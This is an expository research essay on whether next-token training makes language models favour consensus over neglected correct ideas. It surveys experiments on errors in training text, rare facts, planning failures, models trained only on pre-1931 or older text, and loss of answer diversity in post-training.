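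When he recalculated these results with the full list of wrong answers, the correct share was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two. The apparent gain came from splitting the probability of error between two answers. He also tested a single false rule that required the network to store up to 64 constants, and the correct share did not rise as the rule became more complicated. He therefore withdrew the claim that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system. He also withdrew the claims that the preference appears at every model size and that networks favour a coherent error over the truth when the two are equally common. He still interprets the results as compression, but no longer says the experiments measured it.

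The remaining findings still need replication. They come from one author, the networks are far smaller than commercial ones, and nearly all the text is synthetic mathematics. Each problem has one correct answer and a program can list the possible errors, whereas nobody can list every wrong opinion about a subject like migraine. The results may also depend on the network's design. A 413-million-parameter network with the older GPT-2 design scored only 51.2% against scattered errors on unseen problems, while one of almost the same size with a newer design scored 56.8%.

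### When errors outnumber the truth

Neglected ideas are usually outnumbered in text, so an even split is an easy test for them. Krestnikov also trained 86-million-parameter networks on texts with one, two or four wrong solutions, with scattered errors, for each correct one. A network that copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50%, 33.3% and 20% of the probability. The actual shares were 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1%. Restricting the last comparison to solutions of equal length reduces 36.1% to 31.4%, still well above 20%. He trained only two networks for each mixture, and he concludes that the preference for correct solutions does not shrink as errors become more common, without claiming that it grows.

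The correct solution had a share of only 36.1%, but the other 63.9% was spread over about eight wrong solutions on average, or roughly 8% each. The correct solution will therefore often have been the most likely single answer, and a low temperature would tend to select it. In this setting, a correct answer can become the default even when only one in five texts states it.

The effect reverses when most of the solutions share a coherent error. Krestnikov tested this by training networks of 3.5 million parameters on texts in which each problem appeared once, with either a correct or a false solution. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the networks gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs. When 80% followed it, they did so in 90%. Because these percentages count problems rather than measure probability, they don't show that training exaggerates a majority.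 A network that copied frequencies perfectly would favour the false solution on every problem whenever the false rule had a majority. Still, being correct gave the minority solutions far too little advantage to overcome the majority.

### Facts that few texts state

A view can also be hard to learn because it is rare, even if nobody disputes it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents were relevant to each of thousands of quiz questions. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they treated a document as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an openly available model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten relevant documents and over 55% of those with around 10,000.

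Two further results count against the explanation that rare facts are simply harder. People who could consult the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted about 30% of the training text, consisting of the documents relevant to a sample of questions, and trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. On questions that originally had many relevant documents, this model did much worse than one trained on all the text.

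Larger models did better on rare facts, but the improvement was slow. Extrapolating far beyond the models of 2022, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need about a quadrillion parameters to answer rare questions competitively without looking anything up. They had more success with retrieval, in which software finds a relevant document and gives it to the model with the question. Collecting text from more sources seemed unlikely to help much, because nearly the same facts were rare in five separately assembled collections. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) add in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that common evaluation practices obscure how models perform on rare knowledge.

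Kandpal and colleagues measured the number of documents, not the share of writers who hold a view. A position held by 1% of the people who write about a famous controversy may appear in more documents than an undisputed fact about a minor poet. A model may therefore learn a minority view easily if the question is much discussed. The magnesium treatment for migraine was at greater risk of being missed because it had only a handful of early papers and few citations.

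*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) tested how much false text it takes to displace an answer a model has already learned. The study continued the next-token training of Qwen2.5 models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, on passages about 52 well-known topics. Some of the passages were false, for example naming the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest animal. When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the passages were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. Many of the remaining answers matched neither the true version nor the false one.

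So an even split in the new text was not enough to overturn most of what the models had learned before. Churina and colleagues were studying misinformation, but next-token training has no label for which version is true, so the same resistance to change could keep a model repeating a mistaken consensus after it has seen a correct alternative. The resistance isn't very strong, however. When all the new passages were false, answers began to shift after only about 100,000 tokens, and answers about common, concrete facts shifted more than answers about specialised ones.

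### Connections that no text states

Derivable ideas raise a different difficulty, because the model has to find a connection before it writes the sentence that expresses it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a small puzzle on which ordinary next-token training fails to teach this skill. Several paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write the one that reaches a given goal. It receives the links in random order, with the centre and goal marked. The puzzle is easy to solve backwards from the goal, since only one link leads into each point along the way.

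Networks trained on 200,000 such puzzles reproduced every training answer but could only guess on new ones, so with five paths they were right about one time in five. Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the failure to the way training presents the answer. When a network learns to predict the third point on a path, it is given the correct second point and only has to look up the link between them. It soon learns to predict every later step this way, which leaves only the first step, where it must choose between the paths. By then, the later steps no longer help it learn how the whole path fits together. They call the shortcut a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues.

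When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the networks write the path from goal to centre, even networks trained from scratch solved the puzzle. Hiding the earlier steps during training, so that the network had to predict the whole path from the puzzle alone, worked only on some of the easier graphs. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports the same failure, with accuracy of about 50%, which rose to 100% under a training objective that doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. In *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), ordinary next-token training succeeded once the training text mentioned a later point on the path before the path itself. The failure therefore comes from combining next-token training with text that leaves out the plan. Scientific papers often leave out the plan too, since they present a finished argument and rarely describe the search that led to it.

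Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, extended the argument from puzzles with one right answer to tasks with many. In two of their four tasks, the model has to find connections in a network it has learned. In the simpler one, each "parent" has several "children", and the model has to write two children of the same parent, followed by the parent. In the other, it has to find three points that are all linked to one another. In the remaining two tasks, the model constructs a new pattern by writing a jumbled list of links that, when put in order, must form a circle in one task and a line in the other. The score is the share of outputs that are valid, different from one another and absent from the training data.

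The parent-and-children task loosely resembles Swanson's fish oil discovery, with the thickness of the blood as the parent. The efficient approach is to choose a parent first and then pick two of its children. But the training text puts the children first, so a next-token learner can learn to name the parent from the two children before it, without learning to choose a parent in advance. It then has to learn which children go together pair by pair. With 100 parents of 50 children each, there are 5,000 links between parent and child but nearly 250,000 ordered pairs of siblings. A next-token learner therefore needs far more examples, and with too few it tends to repeat its training examples.

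Nagarajan and colleagues compared this with multi-token training, in which the model is also trained to predict the whole output at once without seeing its earlier parts. On the two discovery tasks, multi-token training raised the score of a 2-billion-parameter model nearly fivefold, and the model copied much less of its training data. Diffusion models, which start from a fully masked sequence and fill it in over several rounds, also scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of similar size.

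Nagarajan and colleagues also tried introducing randomness at the input rather than through sampling. They put a meaningless random string in front of each training example, then gave the trained model a new random string for each new output. With these strings, even greedy decoding produced varied and valid results, while the 2-billion-parameter model without them produced almost nothing new and valid, even with temperature sampling. The strings made the outputs more diverse but did not reduce copying. The researchers don't know why the method works. They suggest that a random string may let the model settle on one plan at the start, instead of keeping many possible plans open as it writes each token. The model has to be trained with the strings, so a user can't expect the same benefit from adding random characters to a question for an existing assistant.

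These experiments are good evidence that next-token training can be an inefficient way to learn to combine known facts. They are much weaker evidence about scientific discovery, because the new outputs are the same kind of thing as the training examples, every valid one is equally good, and nobody holds a contrary opinion about any of them. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to narrow with more training data, and in a trial on summarising news articles, multi-token training increased diversity only slightly. They did not test reinforcement learning. They also did not test models that write out their reasoning before answering, which could name the parent before the children.

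### Errors that agree with one another

A neglected but correct idea is hardest to learn when those who are wrong share one consistent mistake, because scattered mistakes split their support. Krestnikov compares the coherent error in his experiments to the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA, a test for released models. He found a similar result in ordinary prose after consistently swapping names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Networks trained on an equal mixture of true and altered paragraphs favoured the true version in only 46–49% of pairs.

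An error can compete with the correct answer even if it varies from problem to problem, as long as a network can learn to predict it. In one of Krestnikov's experiments with larger networks, the wrong answer was off by one of ten amounts, and the last digit of a number in the problem determined which. The correct answer's share of the probability fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%, compared with about 55% when the error was unpredictable. It was still nearly twice as probable as the wrong answer that the rule selected, so the result does not show that the networks favored the false system. Roughly a third of the probability went to other wrong answers, so the networks may just have become worse at arithmetic.

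Models can also favour sources that usually agree with the majority on questions where there is no majority. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. When equal numbers of newspaper-style and novel-style texts disagreed, the model favoured the newspaper version in 63.9% of tests. It also favoured well-spelled texts over misspelled ones. To find out why, they attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of the people, additional texts supported one group's version nine times as often as the other's. The model then favoured that group's version for other people too, even though each group had supplied only one biography of them and no other text supported either. Adding texts that mostly agreed with the novels reversed the model's preference for newspaper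 style.

This preference is sensible if the majority is usually right. But a model with this preference will give less weight to sources that often disagree with the majority, even where they are correct, and supporters of a neglected idea may well publish in such sources. Li and colleagues studied fine-tuning on invented facts and lacked the computing budget to check whether pretraining on real text produces the preference in the same way.

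Models may be less likely to favour a coherent error when it conflicts with something else in the text. Krestnikov built checks into some of his problems, so that a result from one area of mathematics had to agree with a result from another. The false rule was as consistent as before, but its results now conflicted. Networks of 3.5 million parameters favoured the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2%, and networks of 86 million favoured it in 60.5%, up from 51.4%. He measured this only with the pairwise comparison that had given misleading results before, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Networks also favoured the correct solution over one false rule without any added checks. That rule made only the first multiplication wrong and left the rest of the solution correct, and networks of 86 million parameters favoured the correct solution in 55.6% of pairs. Krestnikov has not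 tested an explanation for this exception.

Real orthodoxies are usually internally consistent but conflict with some other evidence. The astronomy textbooks of 1633, for example, agreed with one another but conflicted with Galileo's published observations of Venus. A network trained on the texts of that time would need to connect those observations to the theory they contradict.

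## Models trained only on old text

Current models are hard to test on neglected ideas. If experts have since accepted an idea, the model was probably trained on text saying it was right, and if they haven't, nobody can be sure that it is right. A historical-cutoff model, trained only on text written before a chosen date, avoids both problems. Felin and Holweg's imagined model of 1633 would have been one. An experimenter can ask such a model about something that the experts of its period got wrong, and its training data in principle contains only the arguments available at the time. Backtests of modern models have a similar purpose, but they only work for discoveries made after the model was trained.

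Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1913 is a poor substitute for training one only on old text. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, cite evidence that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears only indirectly on the question.

### Hassabis's test

In the best-known proposal of this kind, Demis Hassabis asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (reported in Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

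In this form, the proposal leaves open what would count as passing. A remark that gravity might be a matter of geometry would not be enough, because the English mathematician William Clifford had already speculated in the 1870s that matter is a kind of curvature in space. A better standard would be a set of equations that give numbers the model could not have copied. In 1911 Einstein predicted that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). His finished theory gives about twice that. A model that derived the larger figure from its own equations would meet this standard.

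The 1911 cutoff also makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein introduced the equivalence principle in 1907 and used it again in the 1911 paper, so a model trained on everything up to 1911 would already have the premise that Zahavy thinks language models can't produce. It would only have to derive the equations from that premise, which Zahavy concedes a current model could plausibly do. A 1906 cutoff would also test whether the model could come up with the premise.

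### The models

Levine and colleagues released talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, in April 2026. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They stopped at the end of 1930 because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States. Talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test because its training text includes fifteen years of writing about general relativity. It could still be tested on later ideas. Levine and colleagues suggest Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation and the patents for a helicopter (1935) and for xerography (1942), but they have not yet reported results for these.

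TypewriterLM comes closer to Hassabis's conditions. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe the 7.24-billion-parameter model in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained it on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They mention the Einstein test as a possible use for such models but did not attempt it. Almost 98% of the training text comes from books in Harvard's library, and only 0.13% comes from a collection of Royal Society papers.

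The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks…* reported in the spring that talkie's developers aimed to build a GPT-3-level model by summer 2026 and thought they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text. No such model seems to have appeared by early October. In September, Yakura and colleagues still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind, and the survey of existing models in *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) lists no larger model.

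### Surprise, recall and reasoning

Most published measurements concern whether the cutoff holds and how capable the models are. One measure is surprise, the training penalty for a new passage divided by the passage's length. Levine and colleagues calculated Talkie's surprise for nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. It rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, while a modern Llama model showed none.

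These results are good evidence that the models have read little about later events, but they show little about the models' foresight. A description of the Moon landing contains names and terms that nobody used in 1930, so a model would give the description a low probability even if it gave space travel a high one. A test of foresight would have to compare the description of each event with an equally unfamiliar description of something that didn't happen.

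Luo and colleagues also asked several models what each event was and when it happened. The table shows the share of events for which a model with some post-training gave the right year and correct information that wasn't already in the question.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
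| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% |

Even the best model failed on about two thirds of the events it might have read about. Before post-training, talkie succeeded on only 2.9% of them. Post-training may have taught it some facts, but most of the gain probably came from learning to answer questions. If so, a base model's failure to produce an idea on request is weak evidence that it never learned the idea.

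The models are also weak at elementary science. On the harder part of a multiple-choice science test for schoolchildren, where guessing would score about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size, scored 51.6%. Modern models even do better on questions about the past. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for how well models represent earlier periods, the chat version of talkie scored 22.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2.

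The closest thing to a test of new ability is writing programs in Python, a language created decades after talkie's cutoff. Levine and colleagues showed historical models a few short Python programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The historical models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, though they improved with size. According to The Decoder, every correct answer was a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, talkie worked out how to decode a cipher by replacing an addition with a subtraction. This shows some grasp of inverse operations, but far less ability than inventing the computer required.

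### Asking talkie about the future

Users have also asked talkie about the future. The Decoder reports that talkie's answer to one user described a second world war as unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", although it also listed places where one might start. That looks like the hopeful opinion of 1930. But Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable* reports that another user got a prediction of a world war in 1936, as well as a prediction that the Sun would have stopped shining by 1999. Each answer is one random sample, and the wording of the question affects the odds, so finding talkie's default answer would take many samples and several wordings.

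The same goes for an exchange more relevant to neglected ideas. In the late 1930s, Claude Shannon showed in his master's thesis that electrical switching circuits follow the algebra of logic that George Boole had published in the previous century. Computer hardware still depends on this connection. In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, Sloan (2026) asked talkie whether electric circuits might correspond in any way to Boole's logic. Talkie answered that they did not, and that the propositions of logic "do not admit of any illustrations drawn from electricity".

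Someone in 1930 could have derived the connection, since Charles Sanders Peirce had described it in an 1886 letter that remained unpublished for decades. Sloan's question also gave talkie a large hint by naming both halves of the connection. But Sloan himself says the test isn't fair, because nobody has trained talkie to reason at length. If sampled again, talkie might have said yes, but that would also have proved little, because agreeing with a suggestion is much easier than working out how a circuit of switches can represent "and" and "or".

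### Attempts to reach quantum physics

A developer named Hla has tried to get twentieth-century physics from GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters trained on about 22 billion tokens of nineteenth-century text. Hla used reinforcement learning to train one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, to explain why the physics of 1900 could not account for certain observations, including radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, and a later version did better.

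This does not amount to rediscovering quantum theory, because explaining why an old theory fails is easier than proposing its replacement. Hla also knew which observations would turn out to matter, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to guess which of many unexplained results called for new principles and which could be explained by more careful work with the old ones.

Some models were also trained on later text than their names suggest. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which Hla describes as the foundation for the physics reasoning models, received extra training on physics texts up to 1905. By then Planck had published his quantum explanation of the radiation from warm bodies, so a model built on it could repeat his explanation rather than derive it. According to the description of *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 base includes some later data, and this variant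 starts from a stricter base. Hla has also trained *GPT-1905*, whose text stops just before special relativity. A success with either of the last two models would be more convincing.

### A model without Copernicus

*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (De Bernardis, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the case of Galileo. It tested whether a model trained on astronomy from before Copernicus would ever generate the claim that the Earth moves. De Bernardis first trained a model of 110 million parameters on general English from which he had removed astronomy. He then trained it further on a mixture that was 80% pre-Copernican astronomy, including Ptolemy, Aristotle and Sacrobosco.

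He wrote 112 openings in the style of a medieval scholar for the model to continue. A quarter of them concerned puzzles such as why the planets sometimes appear to move backwards. The others were direct questions, declarative statements and general prompts. He sampled 15 continuations of each opening before the astronomy training and another 15 after it, or 1,680 each time. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled the continuations.

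After the astronomy training, the share of outputs that mentioned the Earth moving fell from 8.3% to 5.7%. The share that clearly favoured a stationary or central Earth also fell, from 3.3% to 1.9%, while the share with no clear position rose from 41% to 55%. The model had picked up the cautious style of its sources, using phrases such as "it would seem" more often, but it did not support Ptolemy more consistently.

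About 94% of the outputs behind these numbers were only partly coherent, and the label for mentioning the Earth's motion applied whether or not the surrounding argument made sense. One output after the astronomy training contained the claim that "the whole earth moves on its axis, and revolves naturally about one center". The judge labelled it heliocentric, although it did not name the Sun as the centre and the sentences around it were muddled.

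A heliocentric theory uses the Earth's motion to explain other observations, such as why Mars appears to move backward when the Earth overtakes it on a smaller orbit. If the model had found anything like this theory, it should have mentioned the Earth's motion when asked about such puzzles. But more than four fifths of the mentions came from the direct questions. On the astronomy prompts, the rate fell from 3.8% to 1.9%, or about 8 outputs out of 420. A model that recombines words about the Earth, spheres and motion will produce a few such sentences by accident.

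The model may have learned its heliocentric sentences from recent text in its training data. There were too few medieval texts to teach a model English, so De Bernardis's general collection included relatively recent literature and history. He deleted passages that mentioned Copernicus, Galileo or the Earth's orbit, but a novel can imply that the Earth moves without using any of those terms. He takes the low rate of heliocentric outputs as a sign that the filter generally worked. But the model mentioned the Earth's motion more often before it was trained on the astronomers than afterwards. It can't have inferred that motion from Ptolemy's observations before it was trained on them, which suggests that the filter missed some passages.

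The astronomy collection also includes *On the Heavens*, in which Aristotle describes and argues against the Pythagorean view that the Earth circles a central fire. If that passage survived the filter, the training text presented the moving Earth as a minority view, and a model could repeat it without discovering anything. A smaller project, wal.sh's *presci-6L256d*, uses only English texts composed before 1543, which leaves it with 306 texts and a model of under 18 million parameters.

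De Bernardis also trained Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model, on the same astronomy texts. The share of heliocentric outputs fell from 21.4% to 2.7%, and the share of geocentric ones rose from 8.2% to 15.9%. Qwen's original training data almost certainly covered Copernicus, and De Bernardis notes that the light training on old texts can't reliably remove such knowledge. It mainly changed the model's style. The share of outputs that explained the heavens in premodern terms rose from about a third to about two thirds, but around 24% of these premodern outputs were geocentric both before and after the training. A model may therefore stop stating a correct view because it has started to imitate the style of writers who didn't hold it.

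### How later knowledge gets in

Leakage affects the larger models too. The Decoder lists several ways later text can get into the training data, such as a new preface in a reprint, an editor's footnote or a wrong date in a library catalogue. Despite a filter, talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaked answers, on the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other serials that the library had dated by their first volume.

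Liu had more trouble with classical Chinese texts, many of which are undated. His first collection was meant to stop at 1840, and he dated many of the books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines. This rule misdated work by Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth century because his surname matches the name of the Liang dynasty. After rebuilding the collection, Liu still found at least four books that appeared to be later works, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of his tests on the finished model revealed this contamination. The model did predict later events less well relative to a modern model, but the decline was gradual and began with events decades before 1840. Liu links this early start to the court chronicles that dominate his later material, which end in 1820.

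The low leakage rates in Luo and colleagues' table are therefore only partly reassuring. TypewriterLM correctly recalled only 6.2% of the earlier events, so its training text could have described many later ones that it cannot recall. A general test of events might also miss the one passage that matters. For example, a journal founded in 1890 could publish an article explaining relativity in 1920. If the library dated every volume to 1890, a model with a 1913 cutoff would train on that article.

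Post-training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during reinforcement learning, and acknowledge that this affects its behaviour in anachronistic ways. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by limiting TypewriterLM's example answers to words from the historical source passage and a short list of others, such as "the" and "this", but modern models still wrote or selected some of the material.

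Yakura and colleagues explicitly require a sealed cutoff for both the base model and the system people use. They ran a randomised experiment in which 240 people talked to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predicted its judgements. They found that talking to talkie reduced participants' tendency to see the past as more moral than the present. They caution that such an experiment doesn't establish what people in 1930 believed. They also point out that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff, so it is hard to attribute any difference between the models to the cutoff date.

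### What a failure can show

The confounds mostly make a historical model look worse than its training objective alone would. TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens, many containing scanning errors, while modern models are trained on trillions. According to The Decoder, talkie's developers found that training on text from standard scanning software gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer scanning models might make fewer errors, but Yakura and colleagues note that the developers avoided them because such models can insert modern facts into old text.

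Relativity also raises a language problem. Einstein published his early papers in German, as did most of the physicists who responded to them, but talkie and TypewriterLM learned from English text. An English-only model with a perfect 1911 cutoff would have read much less of the relevant physics than Einstein had.

The wording of the questions can bias the result in either direction. A questioner who knows the answer may give it away, as Sloan's question partly did, or may use terms that the model has hardly seen. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a commonsense test in nineteenth-century prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the modern Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

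If a model of talkie's size would fail to discover relativity whether or not next-token prediction favours the consensus, its failure is no evidence either way. It would only show that this amount of text and training isn't enough. A failure would be stronger evidence of a pull towards consensus if the same model could do equally difficult reasoning when its sources accepted the conclusion. A success could be informative even at this scale if the experimenter had ruled out leakage and hints.

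Talkie may already be good enough for an easier test, in which it has to recall a minority view instead of devising a new theory. An English translation of Wegener's book appeared in 1924, and geologists debated continental drift in New York in 1926, so talkie's training text probably contains both the idea and the usual objections. Researchers could measure how much probability talkie gives to drift when asked plain questions, and then ask it for the best case for drift. They would need to do the same for some minority views of the 1920s that turned out to be wrong. Otherwise a good defence of Wegener would show only that talkie can defend an unpopular view, not whether it defends correct ones better.

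## What released models say by default, and whether they can depart from it

Released models are far more capable than models trained only on old text, but their training data usually includes what experts now accept. Researchers can still measure how much a released model's answers to a plain question vary, and which stage of training reduced the variety. They can also give a model information that rules out the familiar answer and see whether it gives that answer anyway.

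### Fifty metaphors about time

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 questions with no single right answer that people had asked a chatbot. They chose 100 of these and asked more than 70 models each one 50 times, at temperature 1. They then scored how similar the answers were using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Unrelated texts score close to 0 and identical ones score 1.

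In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers appeared to form two groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a small one comparing it to a weaver.

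Random pairs of answers in this data had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2, but they are a poor baseline for judging a score of 0.8 because nearly all of them answered different questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers that address the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original data, about 61% of all same-question pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but much less than the comparison with random pairs suggested. The revised text of *Artificial Hivemind* presents the random pairs only as a guide to the scale.

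Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the two groups of metaphors were really one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and 3.3% to weaving. In a newer set of 15 models, 80.5% of answers compared time to a river. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

The river metaphor may be just as dominant in human writing, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Neither team has a human sample for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

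A metaphor can't be mistaken, so these figures don't directly measure errors. But answers to a disputed question could follow the same pattern, with the orthodox answer as common as the river metaphor and a neglected one as rare as the thief. At the thief's share of 4.5%, 50 answers from randomly chosen models would have about a 90% chance of including it at least once. Rarer ideas would be harder to find. In the newer set, 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors instead of choosing one.

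Language models tend to reuse the same names for fictional characters. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average, about the rate expected if the model chose at random among fourteen equally common names. Elara and Elias were especially common. Banning the most common names made other names common instead, and having the models reason before writing made no difference. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also cite work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to a small collection of 3,053 stories added late in training, as part of its post-training data.

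### Where the variety goes

To find out which stage of training narrows a model's answers, researchers compare base models with the assistants made from them. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use a measure called the branching factor, the effective number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step. If a response has N tokens and the total entropy of the model's choices is H, the branching factor is

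B = exp(H/N).

A model that always chooses among four equally likely tokens has a branching factor of 4. If it chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the branching factor is about 1.4, and at 99% and 1% it is about 1.06.

The Llama assistants that Yang and colleagues tested typically had a branching factor between a fifth and a half of the base models'. The difference was largest at the start of a response, where the branching factor could be 12 for a base model and 1.2 for the assistant. With so few plausible tokens left, changing the temperature has little effect. On a science test, the base version of Llama 3 70B lost 19% of its score under the least favourable sampling settings, while the assistant lost 3%.

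The branching factor of base models also usually falls over the course of a response, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text a model had written with random tokens, the branching factor rose sharply and then fell again. This suggests that a model's own earlier output makes its next tokens more predictable. A model that has begun an orthodox answer may therefore become less likely to depart from it as the answer continues. However, the branching factor counts tokens, so a fall could reflect less varied wording rather than less varied ideas.

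Researchers often blame preference training for the loss of variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a study by Kirk and colleagues in which training on human preferences made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change the variety of answers to general instructions. One suspected reason for the loss is typicality bias, the tendency of human judges to prefer familiar text.

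Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked how the variety of Olmo 3's answers changed at each stage of post-training. They compared three versions built from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The Think version learned from 2.3 million worked solutions written by just two other models. The Instruct version learned from example answers with a wider range of sources. RL-Zero used only reinforcement learning, without example answers or preference training. To measure variety, they drew 16 answers to each prompt and calculated how much the meanings differed. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

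| Version | Example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In Think, nearly all the loss of variety came from training on example answers, which left preference training little to remove. Instruct started from the Think model after that training and regained some variety from its broader sources, then lost much of it in preference training. Yang and colleagues found that the main cause varied between models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, training on example answers reduced the branching factor by 42.3%, and preference training reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion version, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%.

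Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues attribute only 38% of the loss on a simple programming test to a narrower range of correct answers, compared with 83% on a test of following precise instructions. They could separate lost errors from lost correct answers only where a program could check them, so nobody can tell how much of the variety lost on a disputed question was error and how much was a correct minority view.

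Answers with similar wording can also disagree. On questions about contested values, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety, but on a second measure, which is based on logical contradictions, its answers still contradicted one another more than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the answers expressed different positions or were incoherent. Instruct's answers became more alike on both measures.

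### How much of this is due to prediction

These results don't rule out next-token prediction as a cause of the pull towards consensus, because fine-tuning on example answers, a form of post-training, is also next-token prediction. Think lost most of its variety because the text it learned to predict came from two models, which presumably wrote in similar ways. With the same objective, text from a wide range of authors would have given it a wide range of answers to learn.

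Skobelev and colleagues give a mathematical version of this point. They measure variety by how often two independent answers to the same question match. If 90% of people answer A and 10% answer B, two randomly chosen people agree 82% of the time. A model that answers A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time gives matching answers 98% of the time, which is 16 percentage points too often. Skobelev and colleagues prove that this gap can never exceed the square root of the model's excess loss, which is its average loss minus the lowest loss achievable. Here the excess loss is 0.14 nats and its square root is 0.38, so the gap of 0.16 is within the limit. The gap must approach zero as the excess loss does, so a model that predicts people's answers well cannot lose much variety.

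In these experiments, four small models that had already gone through post-training gave answers that were sometimes less varied than people's and sometimes more varied. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human respondents did. On programming problems, the ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models' programs were more varied than those of human programmers. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought the survey ratios close to 1 and moved the programming ratios towards 1 from both sides.

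A ratio of 1 doesn't make a model more likely to be right. A model that gave B 90% of the time and A 10% would have the same ratio as one with the correct shares, 90% A and 10% B.

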